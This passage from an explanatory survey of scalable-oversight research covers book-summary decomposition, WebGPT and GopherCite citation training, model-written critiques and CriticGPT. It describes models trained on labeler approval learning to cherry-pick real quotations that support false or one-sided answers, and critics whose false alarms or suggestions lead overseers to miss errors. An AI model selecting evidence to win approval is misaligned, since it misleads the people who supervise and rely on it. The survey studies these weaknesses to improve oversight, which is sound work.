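The mistakes also resemble those in the book summaries. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, which was clear from the full review. It mentions, for instance, that one of them is a college graduate. But the clues were scattered, and the second expert could answer only with short quotations, none of which was enough on its own to correct the impression. In other cases the argument left out a crucial piece of evidence and judges did not notice. The second expert could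 not point out the gap, because a quotation cannot show that something is missing.

Ought proposed letting the second expert explain objections in words, simplifying the individual steps, and building larger trees, but had not tested any of these changes. Explanations would probably have helped with the high-school example. Larger trees might help when evidence is spread out, but they also add steps where information can be lost.

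In a second experiment, players worked in relay on difficult math and programming problems. Each had about ten minutes to read earlier players' notes, make some progress and pass the work on. The relay went badly. Some players inherited a ten-page document and spent most of their turn reading it. Players made more progress when the notes named a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, because they could do that without understanding the whole problem.

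*Solving math problems by relay* draws more cautious conclusions than skeptics of decomposition, who have treated the relay as strong evidence for their view. The groups found the problems hard to solve, and it was unclear whether the cause was the problems, the teams or the software. A relay is also a poor imitation of amplification, because each player received the entire problem and a growing set of notes, while the person in Christiano and colleagues' proposal receives a small question and the answers to a few smaller ones.

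Ordinary work offers a better argument for skepticism. Companies have strong financial reasons to divide difficult projects cleanly among specialists, but they often struggle to. An engineer working on a laser may find that the best solution is to change the software, or that the customer never needed the feature causing the trouble. Somebody must understand both parts to see this, so people on such projects spend much of their time explaining things to each other. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each could not replace ten people who know the project well. Similarly, a business owner who also knows contract law will probably write a better contract than an owner and a lawyer who each know half of what matters.

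One reply to this argument is that copies of one model do not compete for promotion, and they can all use a working method that one of them learns, whereas a company has to train every employee. Another is that a tree of models can be far larger than any company. Groups of people also build things that no member could have built alone, so splitting up work succeeds in many cases despite the overhead.

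The first reply addresses conflicting motives, but these experiments failed because a person or model working on one part did not know what was important to the others. Nobody in Ought's study had a reason to sabotage the result, and the copies of the book summarizer were not competing. Larger trees do not obviously help with this lack of context. People can divide some work extremely well, as in markets and production lines, but usually after they have learned where to divide it. Amplification would need a model to find good divisions for unfamiliar problems, and then for the parts of those problems. The book project avoided this difficulty by using a fixed rule to divide the text.

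The book project gives neither side much support. Summarizing is unusually easy to split, since a chapter summary is plainly useful for summarizing the book, and the procedure still lost themes and connections. However, the test with questions shows that a better division of the same book can recover some of what a crude one misses.

Many current models can take in a whole novel at once, which removes the most immediate reason for the tree. But a labeler who has not read the novel still can't tell whether a fluent one-page summary has merged two characters or left out the main theme, and a model that reads the book in one pass produces no intermediate summaries to check. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to have labelers judge a summary against the book itself, which would now be much easier to try.

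## Answers that quote their sources: WebGPT and GopherCite

In the book project, labelers working above the leaves of the tree never saw the novel itself. Two later projects showed labelers part of the original source along with each answer. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained GPT-3 models to search the web and answer questions with quoted passages as references. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a system named GopherCite to back each answer with one exact quotation. Quotations are a simpler form of assistance than model-written critiques because software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source.

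Most of WebGPT's questions came from Explain Like I'm Five (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked why society decided that certain words were "bad". A labeler might need hours of research to check whether a paragraph-long answer to such a question is true, but only has to read the answer and a quoted passage to check whether the passage supports it.

### How WebGPT found its quotations

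The WebGPT team built a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, a summary of its past actions and part of the current page. It replied with a single command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling, or finding a phrase on the page. It had no memory of earlier steps apart from the summary.

The model could use one command to copy an extract from the page into a list of references, along with the page's title and web domain. The browser accepted the extract only if the text was on the page. When the model stopped browsing or reached its limit, which was 100 actions in the main tests, it answered the question from the quotations it had collected. The browser hid results from Reddit and Quora so the model could not copy other people's answers.

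For behavioral cloning, the team recorded people's commands and answers as they worked through about 6,000 questions with a graphical version of the browser. The largest model had 175 billion parameters.

Labelers then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, each with its own references. In the full procedure, they rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked how well the sources supported each claim, and chose the more useful answer. Only the final choice trained the reward model, and it was usually the only required step. A comparison still took about 10 minutes on average, over five times as long as comparing two summaries of a book passage.

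Nakano and colleagues did not require labelers to do their own research. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or it was common knowledge. Labelers agreed with researchers on 74% of comparisons, about as often as they had on Reddit summaries.

The best system combined the cloned model with best-of-N, which draws N outputs from a model and keeps the one a scorer ranks highest. For each question, the 175-billion-parameter model produced 64 answers and the reward model picked one. This takes no further training but much more computing per answer. Labelers preferred the chosen answers to single answers from the cloned model 68% of the time. The figure was only 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model, and adding reinforcement learning to best-of-N helped little. The team suggested that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites, and that the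 reward model could then identify which visits had been useful.

Labelers preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, counting ties as half. A model that only imitated the demonstrators would not normally pass 50%, so WebGPT had probably learned something more from the comparisons. New labelers, given only brief instructions, preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The team removed the references for that test.

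The team also tested WebGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. GPT-3 did worse on both measures, even with a prompt that led it to answer "I have no comment" to about half of the questions.

### Plausible answers and supported answers

GopherCite searched less than WebGPT and quoted more strictly. It sent the user's question to Google unchanged, and a 280-billion-parameter language model read long stretches of the resulting pages. The model then wrote a short claim, the title of a page and a quotation from that page. The software restricted the quotation to words that appeared on the page.

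Menick and colleagues asked labelers to judge separately whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation. It was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the labeler that the whole answer was true.

An answer can pass one test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that wear their seeds on the outside. The quoted page said exactly that, so the answer was supported, but it explained nothing and labelers marked it implausible. When asked what day the pubs ran dry in a certain poem, GopherCite gave a date in March 1977. That was plausible, but the lines it quoted from the poem contained no date.

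Labelers also chose the better of two responses, and the team trained the reward model on 33,242 rated pairs. Like the labelers, the reward model had access only to the quotation, not the rest of the page. The team tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches, and on 121 questions from ELI5. The table shows how often labelers found an answer both plausible and supported.

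| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Best system, answering every question | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Best strategy for declining, answering 70% of questions | over 90% | over 80% |

Most of the improvement between the top two rows came from using the reward model to choose among many answers. The best system chose from 64 answers on Natural Questions and 16 on ELI5, where it also used reinforcement learning. On Natural Questions it scored close to the human-written reference answers, which labelers found plausible and supported 83.5% of the time.

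The gain in the last row came from having the system reply "I don't know" whenever the reward model scored its answer below a threshold. Using this score worked better than using the probability the language model assigned to its answer. The reward model could therefore identify many of the answers that labelers would reject. However, a low score meant that labelers were likely to disapprove of an answer and did not directly measure whether it was false.

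### Why these are oversight experiments

WebGPT and GopherCite each chose the evidence that labelers used to judge their answers. The labelers' choices trained a reward model, and each system was then optimized toward the answers that model favored, which were those with the kind of evidence that had won approval. In the book project, by contrast, the model was not rewarded for writing leaf summaries that made the next labeler's verdict more favorable.

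Nakano and colleagues suggested extending their method with debate, and described such setups as simple cases of recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification. All three ideas had been proposed in 2018. Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote both the debate proposal and the GopherCite paper, led DeepMind's scalable alignment team. He discussed GopherCite in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022).

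However, neither team's main experiments compared how accurately labelers judged the same answers with and without quotations, so they did not test whether quotations help labelers judge more accurately. The argument that quotations make judging easier is convincing, but the results show only that a model can learn to produce answers and quotations that labelers like. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3, but they did not test this directly because labelers found subtle inventions hard to spot.

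### When a real quotation supports a false claim

On TruthfulQA, GopherCite's answers were rated as supported much more often than as true. Labelers who saw the quotations rated 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When labelers instead saw each answer beside the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, they rated only 22.2% truthful and informative.

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that gave the drink's slogan. The quotation was genuine and the page relevant, and the labelers marked the answer as supported. Their comments suggested that they knew such claims were not literally true.

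Menick and colleagues attributed part of the problem to the requirement that answers quote a source. Hardly anyone has published a page explaining that Red Bull does not make wings grow, so there is little to quote in support of a truthful answer. GopherCite did better on the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, because articles debunking it are easy to find. Some true statements have no short quotation to support them. To show that no US president was ever an AI researcher, someone would have to check every president's occupation.

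WebGPT scored much higher than GopherCite on TruthfulQA, perhaps partly because its labelers were told to consider whether sources were trustworthy, while GopherCite relied on whatever pages Google returned. The scores are not strictly comparable because the teams evaluated answers differently. WebGPT also cited some very unreliable pages. When asked whether you will succeed if you dream of something and make a wish, it answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

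Better sources would not prevent one-sided selection. Suppose someone asks whether a herbal tablet shortens colds. Of ten equally good studies, two found that it does and eight found no effect. If a model bases each draft answer on one study picked at random, each draft has a 20% chance of being positive. Suppose the model writes 64 drafts, and that labelers have tended to prefer clear positive findings to reports of no effect. About 13 of the drafts will be positive, and the chance that none will be is less than one in a million. The reward model, trained on those preferences, will pick one of the positive drafts, so the system will give a positive answer almost every time.

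The labeler then sees a real quotation from a respectable study that supports the answer, but no sign that eight other studies disagree. Declining to answer when the score is low would not help, because this answer scores high. Training on more comparisons of the same kind could make the problem worse, since labelers would keep rewarding the misleading answer.

This example is hypothetical, but both papers describe the danger. Nakano and colleagues wrote that their procedure encourages models to cherry-pick references that labelers will find convincing, and they saw early signs of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept a question's assumptions. In a test with 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, questions that assumed the belief was true, such as why the government faked the moon landing, seemed to produce inaccurate answers more often than neutral or skeptical ones, though the sample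 was too small for a firm conclusion. Both teams proposed having an opposing model search for evidence against the answer. In the cold example, that model could quote the other eight studies.

### Citations in current systems

Commercial chatbots now commonly cite sources for their answers, but the sources often don't support what the answers say. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports for 130 queries and used a language model to compare each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. As the team raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and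 from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

These figures may be too pessimistic, because the software treated a citation as covering all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, and the judging model counted uncertain cases as failures. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found citation accuracy between 40% and 80% across search and research systems. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from another benchmark that range from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Developers have since released newer models, so these numbers are better evidence that the weakness persists than of its present size.

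Readers often fail to notice the weakness. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but few readers seem to check. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found in a user study that people clicked on references only about 12% of the time with ChatGPT, the highest rate among the systems tested.

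*Search Arena* (2025) has the result most relevant to WebGPT's training method. It analyzed users' votes between answers from models with web search and found that irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as citations that supported the claim, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Training a reward model on such votes would do little to make it favor answers with real support. More careful judges may provide a better signal. In *SciArena* (2025), people judging answers about scientific literature preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) similarly found that human judges penalized mismatches between the citations in the text and the reference list.

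Evidence can help people catch errors if they use it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to fact-check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Without help, people were right 75.1% of the time, while an AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the human raters' majority vote was more accurate than the AI.

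The team then showed people different parts of the AI's work on those harder sentences. The AI's verdicts, explanations and confidence scores made people rely on it too much, but search results and quoted evidence alone did not. When people with this evidence judged the uncertain sentences and the AI judged the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, up from 89.3% when people had no assistance. The evidence stopped helping once people had enough practice at the task.

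Nakano and colleagues hoped for this kind of benefit, but the evidence here came from a separate fact-checker. WebGPT chose the quotations for its own answers and was rewarded when they convinced the labeler. Selected evidence may also work less well for longer answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping readers verify AI answers about a document. Readers missed more errors when they were given a language model's explanation. When the answer was a list or summary, they were somewhat less accurate with either of the two aids tested than with the full document.

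## Model-written critiques: do they help people find flaws?

WebGPT and GopherCite gave labelers quotations supporting an answer. In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained a model to write short critiques of summaries, and counted how many flaws labelers found with and without them. Different labelers judged the same summaries under the two conditions, so the experiment measured the effect of the assistance, which the main experiments on quotations had not done.

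### How the critic learned

The base task was topic-based summarization, in which a summary covers one aspect of a text. In one example, the narrator of a short story describes a quiet king who does every job himself, and the ending reveals that the king is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The answer to a question about the story's setting described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should mention the video game.

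Labelers wrote more than 6,000 questions and summaries for over 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. They chose topics that a reader could not cover just by searching the text for keywords.

The team collected its data in three rounds, because labelers needed model outputs to criticize. In the first round, labelers wrote questions and summaries, and the team trained a model to write similar summaries. In the second, labelers rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7 and wrote critiques of them, each about a single flaw. A summary with no critiques counted as flawless. In the third, the model wrote 8 to 16 critiques of each summary, and labelers marked as helpful those that pointed out a real shortcoming. For topic-based summarization, the final training set contained about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 helpfulness judgments.

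After each round, the team trained a single model on all the data so far, using only behavioral cloning. The finished model could write a summary, predict whether labelers would find fault with it, write a critique, and predict whether labelers would call the critique helpful. The last prediction gives a helpfulness score:

helpfulness score = P(Yes) / [P(Yes) + P(No)]

Here P(Yes) and P(No) are the probabilities the model assigns to the two replies when the question is whether the critique is helpful.

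Training one model to both summarize and critique made the critic as capable as the summarizer. A weaker critic might have missed the summarizer's errors. The team also studied whether a model can put into words every flaw it detects.

### The experiment

For each question, the model wrote one answer and a labeler wrote two, an honest one and a misleading one with a hidden flaw. Six labelers who had not seen the text then looked for flaws. Two of them worked on each answer, one with model-written critiques and one without.

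The texts were 2,048 to 3,840 tokens long, mostly longer than those in the training data, so that the assistance would be more likely to make a difference. Labelers had no time limit and were instructed to read only as much as they needed and to list as many different flaws as they could think of.

Assisted labelers saw eight critiques from the model. The team varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, so that the critiques would differ. The software removed duplicates, sorted the critiques by helpfulness score, highest first, and displayed the scores. A labeler could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it.

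Labelers who saw model-written critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who didn't, and they listed more for all three kinds of answer. The table gives the main results for the model's answers and the misleading answers.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of the model's answers (1 to 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
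| Planted flaws found in misleading answers | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques of misleading answers judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

Critiques helped labelers find more flaws with little extra time. In an earlier trial, labelers took about 6.3 minutes per answer both with eight critiques and without any. They listed 0.74 flaws per answer on their own, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight.

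The first two rows of the table do not show that the extra flaws were real. If labelers had accepted plausible complaints about sound summaries, they would also have listed more flaws and given lower ratings.

### Why the team planted flaws

The misleading answers were a way to rule this out. Each had to be clearly wrong, but in a way that would take a reader a long time to notice. It might contradict a hard-to-find passage or leave out an important detail that was easy to overlook. The labeler who wrote it also wrote down the intended flaw. In one case, the misleading answer said that Israeli soldiers came to take Yafa's mother in the winter of 1990, and the model's critique pointed out that they had taken her father.

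A labeler who accepts every plausible complaint will list more flaws, but won't necessarily find the planted one. The writers of the misleading answers checked whether other labelers had found the planted flaws, and judged whether each of the other critiques was valid. Labelers who had help from model-written critiques found 45% of the planted flaws, compared with 27% for those without. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, which puts the difference at about two and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, though its size is uncertain.

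The paper's list of contributions describes this result as finding the intended flaws "50% more often", but the reported percentages imply an increase of two-thirds. The standard errors are large enough that either figure could easily be correct.

The share of valid critiques hardly changed when labelers had help from model-written critiques, which suggests that they did not become much less careful about what they accepted. But they listed more critiques, including more invalid ones. The reported figures imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per misleading answer with help, up from about 0.23 without it. If a developer trained a model on these ratings, each invalid critique could unfairly lower an answer's score.

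Labelers with model-written critiques still missed 55% of the planted flaws. In some of these cases the model may not have mentioned the flaw, which would require a better critic. In others the labeler may have passed over a correct critique, which would require a better way of presenting critiques or more careful labelers.

People wrote the planted flaws to fool other people, so these flaws may differ from the errors models make. Nobody had an independent list of the real flaws in the model's own summaries.

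### What kind of help the critiques gave

The critiques most increased the number of minor flaws and omissions that labelers found, but labelers also found more major and critical flaws and more inaccuracies. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques were nitpicks. In a random sample from their data, all five of the model's critiques of a summary about Mike Pompeo's views on human rights concerned the word "principals", which should have been "principles". Labelers marked three of them as helpful.

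Labelers with help took most of their critiques from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. They took about as many as labelers without help found in total. Since they listed about 50% more flaws, they must have written about half as many critiques of their own as labelers without help did. The model may have already listed the flaws they would have found. Reading eight suggestions may also have made them search less, and they could then have missed flaws they would otherwise have noticed.

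Showing the helpfulness scores may have made this worse, as confidence scores did in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments. Once the raters in those experiments had more practice, an assistant that showed its full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate on the hardest sentences than they were without help.

The task was also easy. Labelers needed at most about ten minutes to judge a summary, and the critic had learned from people in the same pool. The critic probably made labelers more careful, which is useful, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks where being careful is not enough. OpenAI conceded in *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) that summarization was not difficult for people and that its models were no more capable than people. Its long-term goal was to build assistants that people could trust with all the intellectual work of evaluation,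 so that people would only have to say what they prefer.

When labelers compared critiques, they agreed with each other about 75% of the time, no more often than when they compared answers. Agreement rates therefore provided no evidence for the assumption that judging assistance is easier than judging the base task. They did not refute it either, because two critiques can both be correct and differ only in importance, which is partly a matter of taste.

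The team trained the critic only by behavioral cloning, so it was unlikely to write anything a labeler would not have written. This limited both how much it could help and how much it could mislead. Reinforcement learning based on labelers' approval would reward correct objections, but also persuasive objections to sound answers. The experiment did not test whether labelers could tell the two apart.

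### Choosing the better answer

Saunders and colleagues had first tried using critiques to help labelers make the comparisons that RLHF relies on. They took the combined judgment of five unassisted labelers as the correct answer and tested whether critiques brought a single labeler closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small and could have been due to chance. Critiques made comparisons faster, but measuring their effect on accuracy required so much labeling that the team switched to counting flaws.

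The team also tried attaching quotations from the text to each critique. The quotations didn't help labelers find more flaws, but they saved them a little under a minute. Highlighting the longest strings of words shared by the critique and the text saved almost as much time.

The most direct test would have been to measure whether critiques helped people rate summaries faster and more accurately, as judged by others who had read the text carefully. The task was so easy that the effect was too small to measure without an enormous amount of labor. The planted flaws are therefore the clearest evidence in the paper that a model can help people notice subtle errors in a realistic task. This makes the approach promising, but the team never trained the summarizer on assisted ratings, so the paper doesn't show whether the help would lead to a better model.

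### CriticGPT and planted bugs

Two years later, OpenAI applied the method to code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticize code written by ChatGPT, this time using RLHF. In one example, a program was supposed to open only files inside the folder "/safedir", so it checked whether each file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a user could get around the check by giving another folder a name that starts the same way. The path to a file in "/safedir2", for example, also begins with "/safedir".

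The 2022 experiment used planted flaws to test the assistance, and for CriticGPT they were also the main source of training data. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the team did not strictly enforce this. The same contractors then ranked several model-written critiques along with their own description of the bug, and these rankings were used to train CriticGPT's reward model.

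Planting bugs made the rankings more reliable. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code was better, but they agreed considerably more when they knew of a specific bug that a good critique should mention. Critic models trained without planted bugs did much worse in the team's automated tests.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. McAleese and colleagues thought the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because they sometimes didn't know a particular library and some of the bugs were very hard to spot. The team estimated that a model without CriticGPT's special training would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match its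 performance on planted bugs.

Planted bugs tended to be more severe and harder to find than natural ones, and CriticGPT learned to overlook some kinds of error that contractors rarely planted. The team therefore also tested it on code in which a labeler had already found a natural bug. Raters who did not know where the critiques came from preferred CriticGPT's to an unassisted person's 63% of the time.

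### False alarms

CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites invented problems as one reason critics remain imperfect aids to supervision.

Longer critiques contained more real bugs and more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this balance with a search that produced 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest value of

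reward model score + k × number of code passages criticized.

A larger k favors longer critiques. The team did not know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of RLHF.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited them wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, and raters preferred the assisted critiques 60% of the time. Compared with CriticGPT alone, these teams were about equally comprehensive and raised fewer false alarms. Jain and colleagues conclude that assistance improved on the individual person but did not take the team beyond the AI, which is fair in terms of bugs found. The contractors mostly contributed by rejecting bad comments, which still matters if false alarms would otherwise end up in the training data.

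The team also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a labeler had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When a critique claimed to find a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

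This comparison probably overstates the benefit. The first group contained only answers that CriticGPT had already singled out, so it may have had more flaws to begin with. There were also no planted flaws to check against, and some reviewers may have accepted persuasive critiques that were wrong.

Helping people choose the better answer again proved difficult. The team gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques made no significant difference. The team had generated many solutions to each problem to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at critiquing each solution and could not spot the bugs. This was an early critic used without the search procedure, so a stronger one might have helped.

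Critiques helped people list flaws in both projects, but neither project showed that model-written critiques helped people pick the better of two answers. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would produce better labels and therefore better models. They did not test this because of the cost, and they warned that critics could introduce consistent errors into the labels.

### Critics in use

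OpenAI said in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was beginning to build models like CriticGPT into its RLHF labeling process. It also acknowledged that labelers sometimes made mistakes after seeing a false alarm.

In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and uses on every change its engineers propose. In October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. They say CriticGPT influenced their methods but was not suitable for practical use. CriticGPT judged short pieces of code in isolation, whereas the new reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs.

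The team chose to miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, since engineers would ignore a reviewer that wasted their time. They wanted comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment about a bug that would waste an hour later is worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. A comment about a style problem that would waste 6 minutes needs a chance of about 94%. By this standard, many of the minor critiques in the 2022 experiment would not have been worth showing.

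Engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, which suggests that many are useful. However, engineers may also act on mistaken comments, and the figure doesn't measure missed bugs. The rate was 46% for changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent Codex and 53% for those written by people. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer also found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in people's code. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so they may share some blind spots, but the two sets of code also differ in other ways.

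OpenAI keeps this reviewer separate from the automated checks it uses when training models to write code. Those checks aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, because a false alarm during training does not take up an engineer's time. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team may come to treat a review with no comments as proof that its code is safe.

### Critics for models and help for people

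*Critique-RL* (2025) trains a critic by reinforcement learning from exchanges with a model that revises its answers in response to critiques. At first the critiques became more helpful, but the critic's ability to tell good answers from bad ones lagged behind, and training could break down. A two-stage method improved both.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses critiques from a weaker model to train a stronger one. To remove misleading critiques, it keeps a critique only if the stronger model's revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful. The first condition requires knowing which answers are correct, but scalable oversight is meant for tasks where this is not known.

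Recent evidence on whether assistance helps people is less encouraging. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 items, which included possibly deceptive model outputs and possibly unsafe plans by AI agents. They tested one kind of assistance that offered up to three candidate answers with short justifications, and another that split the question into subtasks and filled in most of the answers.

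Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But people with help corrected far fewer of the model's mistakes. On questions that the model got wrong when it answered alone, groups of three people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with candidate answers. The subtasks came from a different model, and on the questions that model got wrong, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Better results on the questions the models got right offset most of the loss with candidate answers and more than offset it with subtasks. For detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with subtasks.

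Both kinds of assistance suggested answers, whereas a critique gives the reader a reason to doubt one. The researchers also caution that their comparisons do not establish cause and effect. Still, the results suggest another way to use planted flaws. Researchers could take the flaws that none of the model's critiques mention and compare how many of them people find with and without the critiques. If people find fewer with the critiques, the critiques are making them overlook errors they would otherwise have caught, even if they find more flaws in total.

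## Can a model explain the flaws it can detect?

When a critique left out a planted flaw, the model may not have detected it, or it may have detected that the summary was bad but failed to write a critique that a person would recognize as correct. Saunders and colleagues try to measure the second kind of failure in the second half of their paper. They also examine whether larger models are better at critiquing their own work. If models' answers became convincing faster than their critiques became useful, each new model would be harder to supervise than the last.

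### Self-critique in larger models

The team compared five pretrained models, ranking them by fine-tuning loss rather than parameter count because they had learned from different pretraining data. This loss is the average of −log p over the tokens of text that labelers wrote, where p is the probability the model gave to each token, so a model that predicts the text better has a lower loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−2), or about 14%, and a loss of 1.5 to about 22%. All five models were fine-tuned on the same data, and among models that were directly comparable, those with more parameters tended to have a lower loss.

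The choice is sensible, but it affects how to read the results. The fine-tuning data included thousands of critiques by labelers, so a "larger" model in this sense had, partly by definition, learned to write more like the people who would rate its critiques.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labelers could find no flaws in the summaries less than 15% of the time for the weakest models and over 30% of the time for the best. Larger models nevertheless wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries. The trend held both when the team counted only summaries in which labelers had found a flaw themselves and when it counted all summaries. Counting all summaries is a harder test for the best models because more of their summaries have no apparent flaws to critique.

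The team also had each model criticize the others' summaries. Larger models were better at criticizing any given model's summaries, but their own summaries were harder for any given model to criticize. The first effect was stronger when models criticized their own summaries, so larger models did better at this too.

Saunders and colleagues did not claim that the pattern would continue. It was less clear on simpler tasks with automatic checkers, and they did not know whether it would hold if both the answers and the critiques were trained with reinforcement learning. Unlike behavioral cloning, reinforcement learning would directly reward a summarizer for answers that labelers cannot fault. Their best model's critiques were also much less helpful than human-written ones.

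### Rewriting an answer after a critique

If critiques contain useful information, a model should be able to use them to improve its answers. For the story about King Steve, the revised summary places the medieval kingdom "in the video game Minecraft". The team compared critique-based rewriting with direct refinement, in which the model rewrites an answer without seeing any critique.

The model could also keep its original answer. It chose between the two versions using a score for how likely labelers were to find a flaw, calculated the same way as the helpfulness score for critiques. This score is called the "critiqueability score" in the paper and the "flaw score" here.

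Rewriting answers, either directly or based on critiques, improved the larger models' answers and did little or nothing for the smaller ones. When the team forced small models to use their rewrites, the ones based on critiques were exceptionally bad. In large models, rewriting based on critiques seemed to beat direct rewriting only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one with the highest helpfulness score.

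That comparison favored critiques, because direct refinement had only one attempt. When the model wrote eight direct rewrites and kept the one with the best flaw score, the result was probably better than any achieved with critiques. Writing eight new answers from scratch and keeping the best did about as well as using critiques, and took roughly as much computing as selecting among them. The flaw score, a single number with no explanation, was at least as useful to the model as its own written critiques.

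*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested several later models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Only OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini improved its answers by criticizing them, and some of the others ended up with worse answers than they started with.

### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues wanted to compare how well a model writes answers, how well it tells good answers from bad ones, and how well it explains what is wrong with the bad ones. These abilities have no obvious common unit. The team solved this by using each of the last two to select among answers the model had written to the same question:

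- **G (generation)** is the average quality of a single answer.
- **D (discrimination)** is the quality of the answer the model keeps from a set of N when it selects by flaw score.
- **C (critique)** is the quality of the answer kept from N when the model writes a critique of each one and a person rates the critiques. The kept answer is the one whose critique is invalid or identifies the least severe flaw.

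Measuring how accurately a model labels answers as flawed would have had two problems. Answers from larger models have fewer flaws, so models would have judged different mixes of good and bad answers. A model could also have scored well by recognizing difficult questions, without assessing the answers. Best-of-N avoids the second problem because all N answers are to the same question.

The main experiments used N = 2. One of the team's measures of quality was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred the selected answer to an ordinary one. Suppose the ordinary answer is one of the same two samples, picked at random. Half the time it is the selected answer itself, and the comparison is a tie, worth half a win. The other half of the time, a perfect selector wins. For any N, the highest possible win rate is

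(1 − 1/N) + ½ × (1/N) = 1 − 1/(2N),

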